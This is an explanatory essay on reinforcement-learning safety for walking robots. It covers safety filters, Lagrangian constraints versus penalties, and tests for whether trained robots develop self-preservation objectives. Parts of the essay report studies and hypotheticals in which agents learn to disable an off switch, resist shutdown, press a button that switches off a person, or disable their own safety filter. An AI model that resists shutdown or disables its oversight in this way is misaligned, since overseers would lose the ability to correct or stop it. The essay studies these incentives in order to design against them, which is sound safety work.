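They then trained a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints to walk while staying out of areas that represented people. Without a filter, the robot stayed out in 80.4 percent of runs. With FAITH, it stayed out in 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered return. A simpler barrier filter, which adjusted only the requested walking velocity, kept it out in 99.7 percent of runs with about the same return. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start, FAITH kept it out of the protected area in 85.5 percent of runs, compared with 84.5 percent for the best barrier filter. FAITH sometimes did this by making the robot fall away from the area.

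Zhang and colleagues defined harm in FAITH as entering a protected area and did not count falls, so the filter does not protect the robot itself. Instead, the reward included ordinary penalties for contact forces, especially on the head and hands. If falls had also counted as harm, a hard push towards a person could have made it impossible for the filter to both prevent a fall and keep the robot out of the protected area. On a real G1, the researchers showed both a recovery and a fall away from the protected area, but did not measure how often either succeeded.

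Another way to learn a filter is to start with a small region where the robot's motion can be predicted well. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to predict the motion, and the filter has to avoid both failures and situations where the model is uncertain. As new data makes the model reliable over a larger region, the filter becomes less restrictive. On a simulated pole-balancing cart and a simulated walker, failures during training fell by a factor of at least 100 compared with established methods. Eisele and colleagues note that the protection carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

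### Removing the filter

Oh and colleagues' theorem applies to a policy together with its filter. If the filter in the landing example replaces every hard landing with a firm one, a policy that always proposes a hard landing earns the maximum of 5, and nothing in training discourages the proposal. Without the filter, the same policy strips a gear on its first landing. It may also never have experienced states beyond the limits, and so never have practiced recovering from them.

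The simulated drone shows how strong this dependence can be. With α = 1, the policy had the highest return with the filter, 214.1, but only 31.2 without it. At α = 10, removing the filter did not change the average return, which suggests that the larger correction penalty had taught the policy to fly on its own. But the filter was still needed, because every policy breached its limits without it, even those with the largest penalty.

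Copying a filtered controller doesn't remove the dependence on the filter either. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, used an expert controller to drive a simulated racing car. The expert broke the limits in 31 of 120 episodes without a filter and in none with one. They then trained networks to imitate the filtered expert, and these networks broke the limits in 24 of 360 episodes when run without a filter. A network never copies its examples perfectly, and its errors can fall on either side of a limit.

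A penalty for unsafe commands has its own bias in this kind of training. Suppose the demonstrated joint speed is 1.6, the limit is 1.0, and the network minimises

½(v − 1.6)² + ½λ(v − 1.0)²

for a speed v above the limit. With λ at 5, the best speed is 1.1. Raising λ brings it closer to 1.0, but no finite weight gets it all the way there. Cao and Borrelli therefore alternated one imitation step with up to eight steps that moved the network's commands towards the filter's corrections. The resulting policies broke the limits in 7 of 720 episodes without a filter, or about 1 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for penalty training at its best weight. They lapped about as fast as networks trained by plain imitation. Cao and Borrelli still consider a filter a sensible fallback when the policy runs.

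### Off switches and whisky

The filter is one of several things that can change a robot's commands. A supervisor may stop the robot, or a damaged motor may fail to execute the policy's command. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies whether learners take such changes into account. In the paper's setting, the program stores the executed action.

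Three of the learners they tested keep a table of values, Q(s, a), which estimate the return after action a in state s. After each step, they update the value of the executed action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + step size × [R + γ × next value − Q(s, a)]

They differ only in how they calculate the next value:

- Q-learning uses the highest value of any action in the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of an action that the policy would choose there.
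- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually executes there, after any override.

The fourth learner used an evolution strategy, which tries variations of whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward. It has no separate estimate for each action, so anything that lowers total reward, including an override, counts against a policy.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal, but a supervisor stops it halfway in half of all runs. The robot can prevent this by first disabling its off switch, a detour that loses it 1 point. On average, the direct route is worth 5 points and the detour 9. Q-learning calculates values as if the robot will carry out the best action at every later step, so it values the direct route at 10 and the robot leaves the switch alone. Virtual Sarsa overvalues the direct route in the same way once its policy has settled on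 the best actions. Empirical Sarsa includes the interruptions in its estimate, so the robot learns to disable the switch.

Langlois and Everitt ran all four learners on two grids, one with an off switch and one with a bottle of whisky. Drinking the whisky earned a small reward, but afterwards the agent's moves were often random and tended to take it away from its goal. The table shows the behaviour each learner favoured after 100 million training steps.

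| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drink the whisky and leave the switch alone for the same reason. Both algorithms estimate future reward as if the agent would execute every action it chooses, so they count the reward for drinking but not the later loss of control. The other two algorithms count both. The result for virtual Sarsa and the off switch is less certain than the table suggests, because individual runs switched between strategies late in training.

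Some kinds of robot damage change the actions a policy commands. After a hard landing, for example, a weakened knee motor might deliver less torque than commanded. If the program stores the delivered torque as the action, Q-learning calculates values as if the robot could still choose full torque later, so it underestimates the harm. Langlois and Everitt conclude that learners of this kind will not detect and avoid self-damage. A separate damage cost could still make the robot avoid it.

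The behaviour depends on whether a learner's estimates include later overrides. Earlier work had suggested that it depends on whether the learner is on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

The proof that Q-learning ends up ignoring overrides assumes that the agent executes every action in every state again and again. A strict safety filter breaks this assumption because it never allows forbidden actions, so the learner gets no data about them. In a table, those actions keep their initial values, while a neural network estimates their values by generalizing from similar actions. Langlois and Everitt also ran experiments only in very small simulated environments, using tabular learners and an evolution strategy, and did not test PPO or a robot.

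### Treating an override as part of the environment

How Q-learning responds to an override depends on which action the program stores. If it stores the agent's chosen move instead of the random one that replaced it, the randomness becomes part of how the environment responds. Q-learning then learns that moves made after drinking the whisky often fail, and avoids the whisky. This works only if the override depends solely on the state and the proposed action, so it would not work with a supervisor who examines the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene.

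An engineer can choose which changes to a command the policy learns from by choosing which version of the command to store. Suppose the policy requests 40 newton-metres, the filter reduces this to 30, and a weakened motor delivers 25. If the program stores 30, an off-policy learner such as Q-learning learns from the effect of the weak motor but not from the filter's correction. It can then learn to avoid weakening the motor, provided the state includes the motor's condition and the loss of reward comes soon enough to affect learning.

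Pizarro Bejarano et al., Zhang et al. and Oh et al. all made the filter part of the environment. This lets a policy adapt to its filter, but it also creates an incentive to avoid situations where overrides reduce its reward. Oh et al. assume that the filter never changes, so the policy can't gain reward by trying to switch it off. If the robot could reach the switch, that assumption would no longer hold, and even a Q-learning agent could learn to disable the filter.

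## Does a damage constraint give the robot a goal of self-preservation?

A constraint keeps damage out of the task reward, but the Lagrangian method enforces the constraint by subtracting λ times the damage cost from that reward, just as a penalty subtracts w times the damage. Whether constraints and penalties give the robot different goals therefore depends largely on what happens to λ.

### The multiplier as a penalty weight

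Suppose a walking robot can choose among three gaits.

| Gait | Reward | Steps in breach of the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 1% |
| Medium | 9 | 2% |
| Fast | 12 | 6% |

The engineer allows breaches on 3 percent of steps. The medium gait stays below this limit and the fast gait exceeds it, so the best policy mixes them. If it uses the fast gait a quarter of the time, its breach rate is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 percent, and it earns 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 12 = 9.75 points.

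The multiplier λ at this optimum is the reward the robot would gain if the engineer loosened the limit by one percentage point. Switching from medium to fast gains 3 points and adds 4 percentage points of breaches, so λ is 0.75. If the engineer replaces the limit with a penalty of 0.75 for each percentage point of breaches, the slow gait scores 5.25 and the other two both score 7.5. The constrained robot's mix also scores 7.5, so no policy beats it under the penalty.

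Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove a general version of this result. For any value of λ, they consider the highest value that any policy can reach of

reward − λ × (breach rate − limit)

In the gait example, this is 12 when λ is 0, 10.5 when λ is 0.5, 9.75 when λ is 0.75 and 10 when λ is 1. The lowest value, 9.75, equals the reward of the best constrained policy, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is zero in every CMDP with bounded rewards in which at least one policy stays strictly inside all the limits.

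Each policy determines how often the robot visits each state and takes each action there. The proof relies on the fact that, for any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, some policy produces that average. A graph of the best reward against the limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. In the example, the best reward rises from 6 points at a limit of 1 percent to 9 at 2 percent and 12 at 6 percent, and λ is the slope of the graph. Neural networks can only approximate some policies, so a small gap may remain when they are used.

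Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalty weights and limits describe the same set of trade-offs. On this view, a constraint gives the robot a goal of staying intact to the same degree that the matching penalty does.

### When no fixed weight works

Under the matching penalty, always walking fast also scores 7.5, so a penalised robot could settle on that policy and breach the torque limit on 6 percent of steps, twice what the engineer allowed. No weight makes the mix the only best policy. The fast gait is best at a weight of 0.74, and the medium gait is best at 0.76.

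*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a counterexample with two places, left and right. The agent maximises its reward while keeping a second total at zero or above on average, and only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right adds 1 to both totals. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which changes neither, or move right, which adds 1 to the reward and subtracts 1 from the second total. If three quarters of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right in a randomly chosen third of those runs. A problem with a single reward always has a best policy that never randomises, so a learner that maximises a weighted sum of the two totals may never find this one.

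The best policy also depends on where runs start. If 60 percent of them start on the left, the agent should move right in two thirds of those. If half or fewer start there, it should always move right. The constrained robot's caution comes from sharing a damage budget across all its runs, so it may take more risks in a situation it rarely faces, whereas a penalised robot can use the same best action however often the situation occurs.

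Adjusting λ during training doesn't solve the problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by the four researchers who proved the zero gap, shows that multiplier methods may still fail to find an optimal policy. In an example similar to the paper's, a robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the corridor between them. A policy that never randomises always turns the same way from the corridor, so it never visits the other room.

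Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the policy λ as an extra input and continuing to update λ while the robot works. In the gait example, the policy would walk fast when λ is below 0.75 and use the medium gait when it is above. A fast stretch exceeds the limit by 3 percentage points and raises λ, while a medium stretch is 1 point under and lowers λ by a third as much. The robot therefore walks three medium stretches for every fast one, which just meets the limit on average. λ works a little like soreness, since it rises after strain and makes the robot walk more gently until it subsides.

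The flaw may matter less on a real robot, which can also walk at speeds between medium and fast. If the reward gained per extra breach falls as the robot speeds up, a single penalty weight can lead it to choose the one speed that meets the limit. The penalised and constrained robots would then walk the same way.

A penalty and a constraint can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study an objective that prefers any policy within the limit to any policy outside it. It ranks policies within the limit by reward, and those outside it by how few breaches they have. In the gait example, this puts the mix first, then medium, slow and fast. No penalty weight gives this order, because ranking slow above fast requires a weight of more than 1.2, while ranking the mix above medium requires a weight of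 less than 0.75. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, no single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce such a ranking.

They acknowledge that any particular policy that doesn't randomise is optimal under some reward. They care about the whole ranking of policies because training on a complex robot rarely finds the best one, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of problems that includes CMDPs. It recasts such a problem as a game in which a second player keeps changing the reward, much as the Lagrangian method keeps changing λ.

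### The value of extra safety

These differences affect how much reward a robot will give up to protect itself. Suppose the robot can put on padded guards before a run. The guards slow it down, which lowers its reward by 0.5 points, but they cut the fast gait's breach rate from 6 to 1 percent. The table compares the best scores with and without guards. The penalised robot's scores include the penalty.

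| Robot | Without guards | With guards | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.75 per percentage point | 7.5 | 10.75 | Guards |
| Constraint, 3% limit | 9.75 | 11.5 | Guards |
| Constraint, 10% limit | 12 | 11.5 | No guards |

The penalised robot uses the guards regardless of the breach rate the engineer would have accepted, and would give up as much as 0.75 more points to prevent the remaining breaches. The constrained robot uses them under the 3 percent limit because they let it walk fast. Under the 10 percent limit, it can walk fast without them, so they would only reduce its reward.

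If the constrained robot can choose before each run whether to wear the guards, it does even better under the 3 percent limit by wearing them on 60 percent of runs. It then averages 11.7 points and uses its whole damage allowance. A penalised robot would have no reason to take the guards off.

Mathematicians call the underlying rule complementary slackness:

λ × (limit − breach rate) = 0

When the robot's damage is below the limit, the constraint is slack and its Lagrange multiplier is zero, so the constraint gives the robot no incentive to reduce damage further. This is the main reason to think a constraint is less likely than a penalty to produce a self-preservation objective.

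Some training methods lose this advantage because they encourage some protection that the limit does not require. The logarithmic barrier that Kim and colleagues used on Raibo always gives a small reward for staying further from the limit, and DeCap starts to remove future reward at 70 percent of the limit.

A constraint can also make a robot more protective of itself than a penalty does. Suppose the robot has to deliver a defibrillator, so walking fast is now worth 100 points. With the penalty, the fast gait scores 95.5, and the robot walks fast all the way. With a 3 percent limit, it still walks fast only a quarter of the time, however urgent the delivery, and λ rises to 22.75. If people would rather have a damaged robot than a late defibrillator, the engineer has to write an exception for such deliveries into the limit.

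### Limits the robot cannot meet

If no policy can meet a limit, λ keeps growing. Suppose the engineer tightens the limit to allow breaches on only 0.5 percent of steps. The slow gait causes breaches on 1 percent of steps, and even a robot standing still has them on 0.8 percent, because people bump into it. As λ rises, the robot first switches to the medium gait and then to the slow one. Once λ passes 30, the robot stops walking, because giving up 6 points of reward to avoid 0.2 percentage points of breaches improves its score. As λ rises further, the robot would give up more and more reward for any further reduction in breaches.

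The engineer had set a limit this robot could not meet, but an observer might think the robot valued its body above everything else. Capping λ prevents this. With a cap of 20, the robot would keep walking slowly, as it would under an ordinary penalty of that weight.

Some limits can be met from most states but not from others, such as when a car is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) therefore train a network to give each state its own multiplier, as Bohez and colleagues did. The multiplier is zero where the car can meet its limit with room to spare, positive where it can only just meet it, and grows without bound where a crash is inevitable. In practice, they treat any multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite.

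When the multiplier is that large, task reward has almost no influence, and the policy does whatever minimises the breach. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same effect and sets a high cap on the multiplier to keep it finite. Almost ignoring the task is sensible for a legged robot that has already tipped too far to recover, because it should stop trying to walk and soften the fall. The method limits extreme caution to states the robot cannot recover from, whereas a single multiplier penalises breaches in all states together, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

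### Breaches that end the reward

Constraints as Terminations (CaT) removes a share of future reward after each breach. It has no budget, so it leaves no slack. Suppose the three gaits earn their points at every step, the discount factor is 0.99, and each breach removes a quarter of future reward. The total discounted reward is about 480 for the slow gait, 599 for the medium one, 476 for the fast one, and 920 for the fast one with guards. The robot therefore uses the guards, much as it would with a penalty, even if the engineer would have accepted a breach rate of 10 percent.

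The loss depends on how much reward the robot still expects. If a breach removes a quarter of future reward, the robot loses 25 points when it expects 100, but only 1 point when it expects 4. A robot trained this way may be careful with its knees at the start of a delivery and take more risks near the end, although a stripped gear costs the owner the same at both times.

Ending a run affects behaviour even if survival isn't part of the objective. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that an agent maximising expected reward treats death as a permanent state with zero reward. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids actions that would certainly kill it, provided it has a better option. If its rewards are always negative, it seeks death. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into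 a suicidal one, though the same change has no effect on an agent that can't die. The proofs concern an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works, and Martin and colleagues warn that real systems may behave differently.

CaT needs positive rewards, and these make any early end to the run a loss, whether a broken leg or an operator causes it.

The threat of termination can also make an agent reckless. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that must stop when their budget of points reaches zero. In their example, an AI assistant has a budget of 10 and one answer left to give. A moderate answer has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 20, an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 percent chance of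 losing 100, an average gain of 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than its remaining 10 points, so its own average gain is 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, and it gives the detailed answer.

The same assistant can become cautious when it has more answers to give. It can also ask a question that always gains 1 point. If surviving this round were worth another 200 points, the question would be worth 201, the detailed answer 199 and the moderate one 188. The assistant's objective does not include survival in either case. A robot near the end of its run could gamble in a similar way if the training program stops counting damage once the robot breaks.

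### Self-protection without a damage cost

A safety filter leaves damage out of the policy's objective, but the policy may still protect the robot because overrides reduce its reward. Suppose a filter corrects every step that would breach the torque limit, and these corrections reduce the fast gait's reward by 1 point, to 11. With guards, the filter intervenes only a sixth as often, so the robot earns about 11.3 and should wear them. If the corrections without guards reduced the reward by only 0.3 points, to 11.7, the robot would earn less with guards (11.45) and should leave them off.

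The robot can also have an instrumental reason to protect itself when the damage limit is slack. Under the 10 percent limit, the robot had no use for guards. It would have a use for them if each step of the fast gait had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall that ends the run, and the guards reduced that chance to a sixth of that. If the robot earns its reward at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total is about 1,092 points without guards and 1,131 with them, so the robot should wear them even though λ is zero.

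The robot's incentive to avoid interruptions comes from the task reward, so no choice of constraint removes it. Engineers usually want a robot to avoid falls that would interrupt its work, but the same incentive could make it avoid an operator who would interrupt it.

### Why a damage limit is no reason to resist shutdown

Switching a robot off usually reduces its future damage, because a robot lying with its motors off exceeds no torque limit and the damage counted at each step is never negative. So neither a damage limit nor a damage penalty, on its own, gives the robot a reason to stay on. If the penalty were the robot's only reward, the best possible score would be zero, which it could get by being off.

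A small change to the reward can reverse this. Instead of deducting 1 point for every damaged step, an engineer might award 1 point for every undamaged step. While the robot is running, the two schemes differ by 1 point per step, so the same way of walking scores best under both. But under the second scheme, the robot loses all its future points when someone switches it off. Whether the reward penalises damage or pays a bonus for staying intact can therefore affect the robot's incentive to avoid shutdown more than whether damage is treated as a penalty or a constraint.

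Some limits, unlike a limit on torque, can also require the robot to keep running. Examples are a rule that the robot has to be upright for 95 percent of the day and, if the robot has to recharge itself, a minimum battery charge. A damage limit could have the same effect if the robot could be damaged while it is off, for example if it is left in the rain, and the training program counts that damage.

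Otherwise, any reason to resist shutdown has to come from the task. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that give more weight to later outcomes will give up more now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. For example, a robot that earns 1 point per step and expects someone to switch it off in 500 steps would give up at most 0.7 points to prevent this if its discount factor is 0.99, and up to 606 points if it is 0.999. Walking controllers trained to look only a few seconds ahead therefore gain little by avoiding a distant shutdown.

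A robot also has to be able to influence its shutdown. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that has no information that people can turn it off and no way to stop them. Raibo is much like MuZero, since it could walk away from an operator only if training had somehow linked the operator to its joint readings, body tilt or requested speed.

### Does self-preservation have to be built in?

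Researchers have publicly debated whether a machine needs a built-in survival drive to protect itself. In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that it does. They wrote that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but AI systems did not evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

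*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the online exchange that followed, in which Stuart Russell described a robot that earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. With 1 point for the coffee and a 1 percent chance of being switched off, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. The best policy is therefore to press the button, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

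Zador replied that a real robot would face retaliation, so pressing the button would rarely be the best solution. Russell answered that it was the best solution to the problem as he had defined it. Both were right. Russell's example shows that a robot can behave this way without a built-in instinct, but it does not show how often real tasks reward such behaviour.

LeCun gave several other replies:

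- The robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would add safeguard terms to the objective and correct it when problems appeared.
- Instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, which is why orangutans, which are not social animals, don't seek dominance.
- Current AI systems learn in advance and then carry out the task without consulting their objective, so they can't spontaneously depart from what they learned.

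The first reply works for a single errand, but a delivery robot that always has another order waiting never reaches that point. The orangutan example is weak evidence because it concerns dominance, and orangutans do try to stay alive. In reinforcement learning, the strength of an instrumental incentive depends on how much reward is at stake. A robot with a built-in penalty of 0.1 for a hard landing might lose 100 points of future reward in a fall, so its instrumental reason to avoid the fall would be a thousand times as strong as the built-in one.

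The reply about training in advance is more persuasive for walking robots. Raibo's network doesn't change after training and doesn't search for new ways to earn reward. However, Langlois and Everitt's experiments suggest that a policy that had learned to block an off switch during training would keep doing so afterwards. The reply is also out of date for AI in general, because newer agents built on language models make and carry out multistep plans.

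The main disagreement was about safeguard terms. Russell argued that designers often choose the wrong objective, and pointed out that Facebook itself had once maximised clicks and later had to stop. LeCun saw the same episode as evidence that people can correct an objective when it causes harm. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, thought the central questions were whether people can reliably give machines the right objectives, and how much risk they should accept if they can't.

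In the coffee example, a limit on damage to the robot's body would not stop it from pressing the button. The safeguard would have to apply to the button itself. A penalty of 0.02 for pressing it is enough when the chance of being switched off is 1 percent, but not when it is 5 percent, because pressing the button then gains 0.05. A limit on how often the robot may press the button does not need to be adjusted as that chance changes. But if the limit is an average of 1 percent of runs, the best policy presses the button in 1 percent of runs, so to prevent every press the engineer would need a filter that always blocks it.

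*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* criticises both sides for arguing informally. It points out that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, a system that didn't evolve may still have one. It argues that the participants should have discussed how likely power-seeking is to be the best policy, or to result from training, for a given task and a range of possible objectives.

LeCun himself later proposed an AI design with a built-in penalty for damage. A 2022 page from his employer, Meta AI, titled *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, describes a fixed module that computes the agent's immediate discomfort, including damage to the agent and breaches of hard-coded rules. The agent acts to keep this discomfort low over the long run. LeCun's 2019 argument implies that such a built-in drive should be stronger than an instrumental one.

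Steve Byrnes, who researches AI motivation, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an AI that tries to avoid pain has a reason to gain control over its situation if it works out that people might cause it pain. Replacing the pain cost with a limit would help only while the limit was slack. If people were likely to push the robot over its limit, it would have a similar reason to avoid them. Byrnes adds that removing pain from LeCun's design wouldn't be enough, because many useful goals create the same incentive.

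Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve its goals. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that intelligence doesn't work this way, since a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources first. Her objection is reasonable for predictions about how an AI will think, but it applies less to reinforcement learning, where trial and error can produce self-protective behaviour without any reasoning about survival.

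The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks a machine would care about surviving only if survival were its core goal, and that this would require a body that has to keep maintaining itself. He imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it uses them, but can overheat when it does. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. A robot with a limit on motor temperature could also put off a job, but because of the limit, which an engineer could raise to get the job done today. It doesn't have to act to maintain its motors the way Di Paolo's robot has to act to maintain its skills.

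### The goal a network actually learns

Multipliers and duality describe the objective that the training program optimises, while a self-preservation objective would be a property of the trained network. Thornley makes this distinction too. His theorems concern a trained agent's preferences, so they don't include the reward used to train it. He also notes that engineers understand little of what happens inside a network trained by trial and error.

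The case for constraints is weaker when the limit is active. Once the multiplier λ has settled at 0.75, the learning algorithm computes each update from reward minus 0.75 times the cost, just as it would if an engineer had fixed the penalty at that weight. If the fixed penalty can leave a network with a self-preservation objective, the constraint can too.

When the limit is slack, the damage cost has no effect on the updates, so the network can't learn anything new about self-protection from it. But λ may have been high earlier in training, when the robot was still breaching its limits often. Habits that the network learned then could persist if they reduced the reward only slightly. For example, a robot might keep stepping around puddles long after it had learned to cross them safely.

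Training data can also fit several goals. A policy that never overloads its knees might have learned to keep torque low, to avoid any damage, or to avoid situations that resemble those in which its runs used to end. All three could produce the same behaviour in the simulator and differ only in new situations. Similarly, the agent that needed keys to open chests kept collecting keys it could not use. A filter doesn't rule this ambiguity out, because a policy trained with one still loses reward when a run ends early.

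The network may also not have learned a goal at all. A controller like Raibo's could protect the robot's knees through separate reflexes, each triggered by particular sensor readings, without any general tendency to keep the robot intact. To find out, researchers have to test whether the trained policy still protects the robot when doing so helps it neither perform the task nor stay within the limits.

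## Testing for damage and for self-protective behaviour

Before accepting a trained robot, an owner needs to know whether it stays within its damage limits. The owner may also want to know whether it protects itself more than those limits require, because needless caution reduces the work it does and could be a sign of a self-preservation objective. Breaches of the limits are easier to test for than excess caution, because a tester can count them.

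### Counting breaches

The tester should count breaches in training separately from breaches in use, because a policy that stays within every limit in use may have broken several robots while it was learning. If the policy learned on the robot being sold, the training count also gives a rough idea of how worn each gear is. If it learned in a simulator, the count matters only to someone who plans to continue training on a real machine. If a safety filter stays on in use, the tester should also record how often it overrides the policy, because the filter may be what prevents breaches.

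Averages can hide the worst breaches, so the record should include the highest load on each joint and the longest continuous time above each limit. For example, two robots might each exceed a torque limit of 57 newton-metres on 0.1 percent of steps. If one peaks at 58 and the other at 90, only the second exceeds the 76 newton-metres that the size-20 gear can withstand momentarily.

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, criticise the habit of judging physical robots by success rate alone. They ask researchers to report the test conditions, several other measures, a statistical analysis and a description of how the robot failed. For damage, the description of failures may be the most useful, because ten breaches at the same knee suggest a different repair from ten spread over the body.

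A robot that falls over at once has little time to break a limit, so a tester who counts only breaches can mistake a failing robot for a safe one. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a run as a failure if the robot doesn't complete its task or if its total cost exceeds a budget. It tested simulated robots from Safety Gymnasium in 10,000 runs per condition. One four-legged robot, trained without a cost limit, went over its budget in 99.8 percent of runs and failed its task in 1.5 percent. With noise in its sensor readings, the same robot never went over budget but failed its task in 93.6 percent of runs.

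### Changed loads and worn parts

The same researchers changed the mass and friction of a simulated car by up to a quarter in either direction, and the failure rate of a policy trained with a multiplier stayed between 4.6 and 5.3 percent. Sensor noise scaled to 5 percent of each reading's range raised that rate to 56 percent. A policy trained without a cost limit went over budget in 20 percent of runs on the original course and in 91 percent on a course with a mildly altered layout. A tester who varies only the load could therefore miss the changes that do the most harm.

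None of these tests included worn parts. On a real robot, the tester can fit a used gearbox or worn feet and repeat the runs. Ideally, these runs would also include a heavy load, because wear and load together may cause a breach that neither causes alone.

The tester also has to decide whether a limit applies to the average or to every run, because a robot can come close to its limit on average and still exceed it in most runs. GS and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a multiplier and a cost limit of 25. In tests without noise, its average cost was 29.7, and no run exceeded 100. They then tried different budgets for each run under small disturbances to the robot's sensors and motors. The upper bound on its failure rate averaged 3 percent with a budget of 100 and 80 percent with a budget of 25.

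### What a clean record proves

If a robot has a probability p of breaching a limit in any one run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the runs are independent. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest breach rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a robot completes 300 independent runs without a breach, the upper bound on its breach rate is about 1 percent. After 20 clean runs, the bound is 13.9 percent, and after 50 it is 5.8 percent. A tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that a robot breaks in fewer than 1 run in 10,000.

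The tester has to count runs rather than commands, because commands in the same run share a floor, a load and a battery and so aren't independent trials. Three hundred one-minute runs at 50 commands a second contain 900,000 commands but at most 300 independent trials. Separate runs can also be related, for example if they all use one robot with the same calibration error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a policy may adapt to such an error in training if it is consistent, but fail when the error changes on another robot or set-up. Similarly, 300 runs without damage on one dry floor are poor evidence about wet floors.

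If the robot sometimes fails, the tester needs more runs. GS and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate below 5 percent, at 90 percent confidence, takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 306 with ten. A robot whose failure rate is close to 5 percent may need thousands. Their multiplier-trained car failed 4.6 percent of 10,000 runs, but they rejected it because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1 percent.

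One suggestion is to keep adding runs for as long as a pass still looks possible. This saves time, but a tester who recalculates after every batch and stops at the first pass will accept bad robots more often than the stated confidence implies. It is safer to fix the number of runs in advance or use a statistical test designed for repeated checks. Testing several conditions causes a similar problem. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the breach rate is at most 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs for a single condition, but about 520 per condition to show it for nine conditions jointly.

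### Four tests for surplus protection

A robot that passes these checks may still be overprotective, and watching it work won't show why. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, points out that an agent that values its own continuation can behave much like one that needs to continue only to do its task. A useful test has to create a situation where the two would act differently. The tests in the table are proposals rather than an established protocol.

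| Test | If the policy only follows its constraint | If it has a self-preservation objective |
|---|---|---|
| Offer surplus protection at a cost in task reward | It declines | It accepts |
| Loosen an active limit | It becomes less cautious where that earns more | It stays cautious |
| Make damage harmless to later reward | It stops protecting itself beyond the limit | It continues |
| Authorise a sacrifice | It accepts the damage | It refuses or delays |

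Suppose a delivery robot can reach the next floor by steps or by a ramp, and each delivery earns 10 points minus 0.1 per second. The steps take 40 seconds, so they earn 6 points, and the ramp takes 50 seconds and earns 5. The robot overloads its knees on 1 percent of commands on the steps and 0.2 percent on the ramp, both within the limit of 3 percent. Falls are equally rare on both routes. A policy that only follows the constraint takes the steps, but one with a self-preservation objective might give up a point to take the ramp.

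By changing the length of the ramp, the tester can measure how much the policy will pay. If it keeps choosing the ramp until the trip takes 60 seconds, it is giving up 2 points to avoid 0.8 percentage points of breaches, or 2.5 points for each percentage point. A policy trained with a damage penalty should pay something too, so the tester has to compare the price with the penalty weight. A weight of 0.75 would justify giving up only 0.6 points. (A walking controller like Raibo's can't choose a route. For it, surplus protection might be a softer gait that follows the requested speed less closely.)

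Loosening a limit is informative only if the limit was restricting the robot's behaviour. Otherwise, loosening it shouldn't change anything. For example, if training allowed breaches on only 0.2 percent of commands, the robot had to use the ramp, and raising the limit to 3 percent lets it use the steps. But a trained network usually has no input for the limit, so it will behave as before whatever its goal. The engineer has to add such an input or continue training under the new limit, then compare the robot with one trained under the loose limit from the start. Further training will also tend to remove a self-preservation objective that reduces reward, so how quickly the caution fades may be more informative than whether it eventually disappears.

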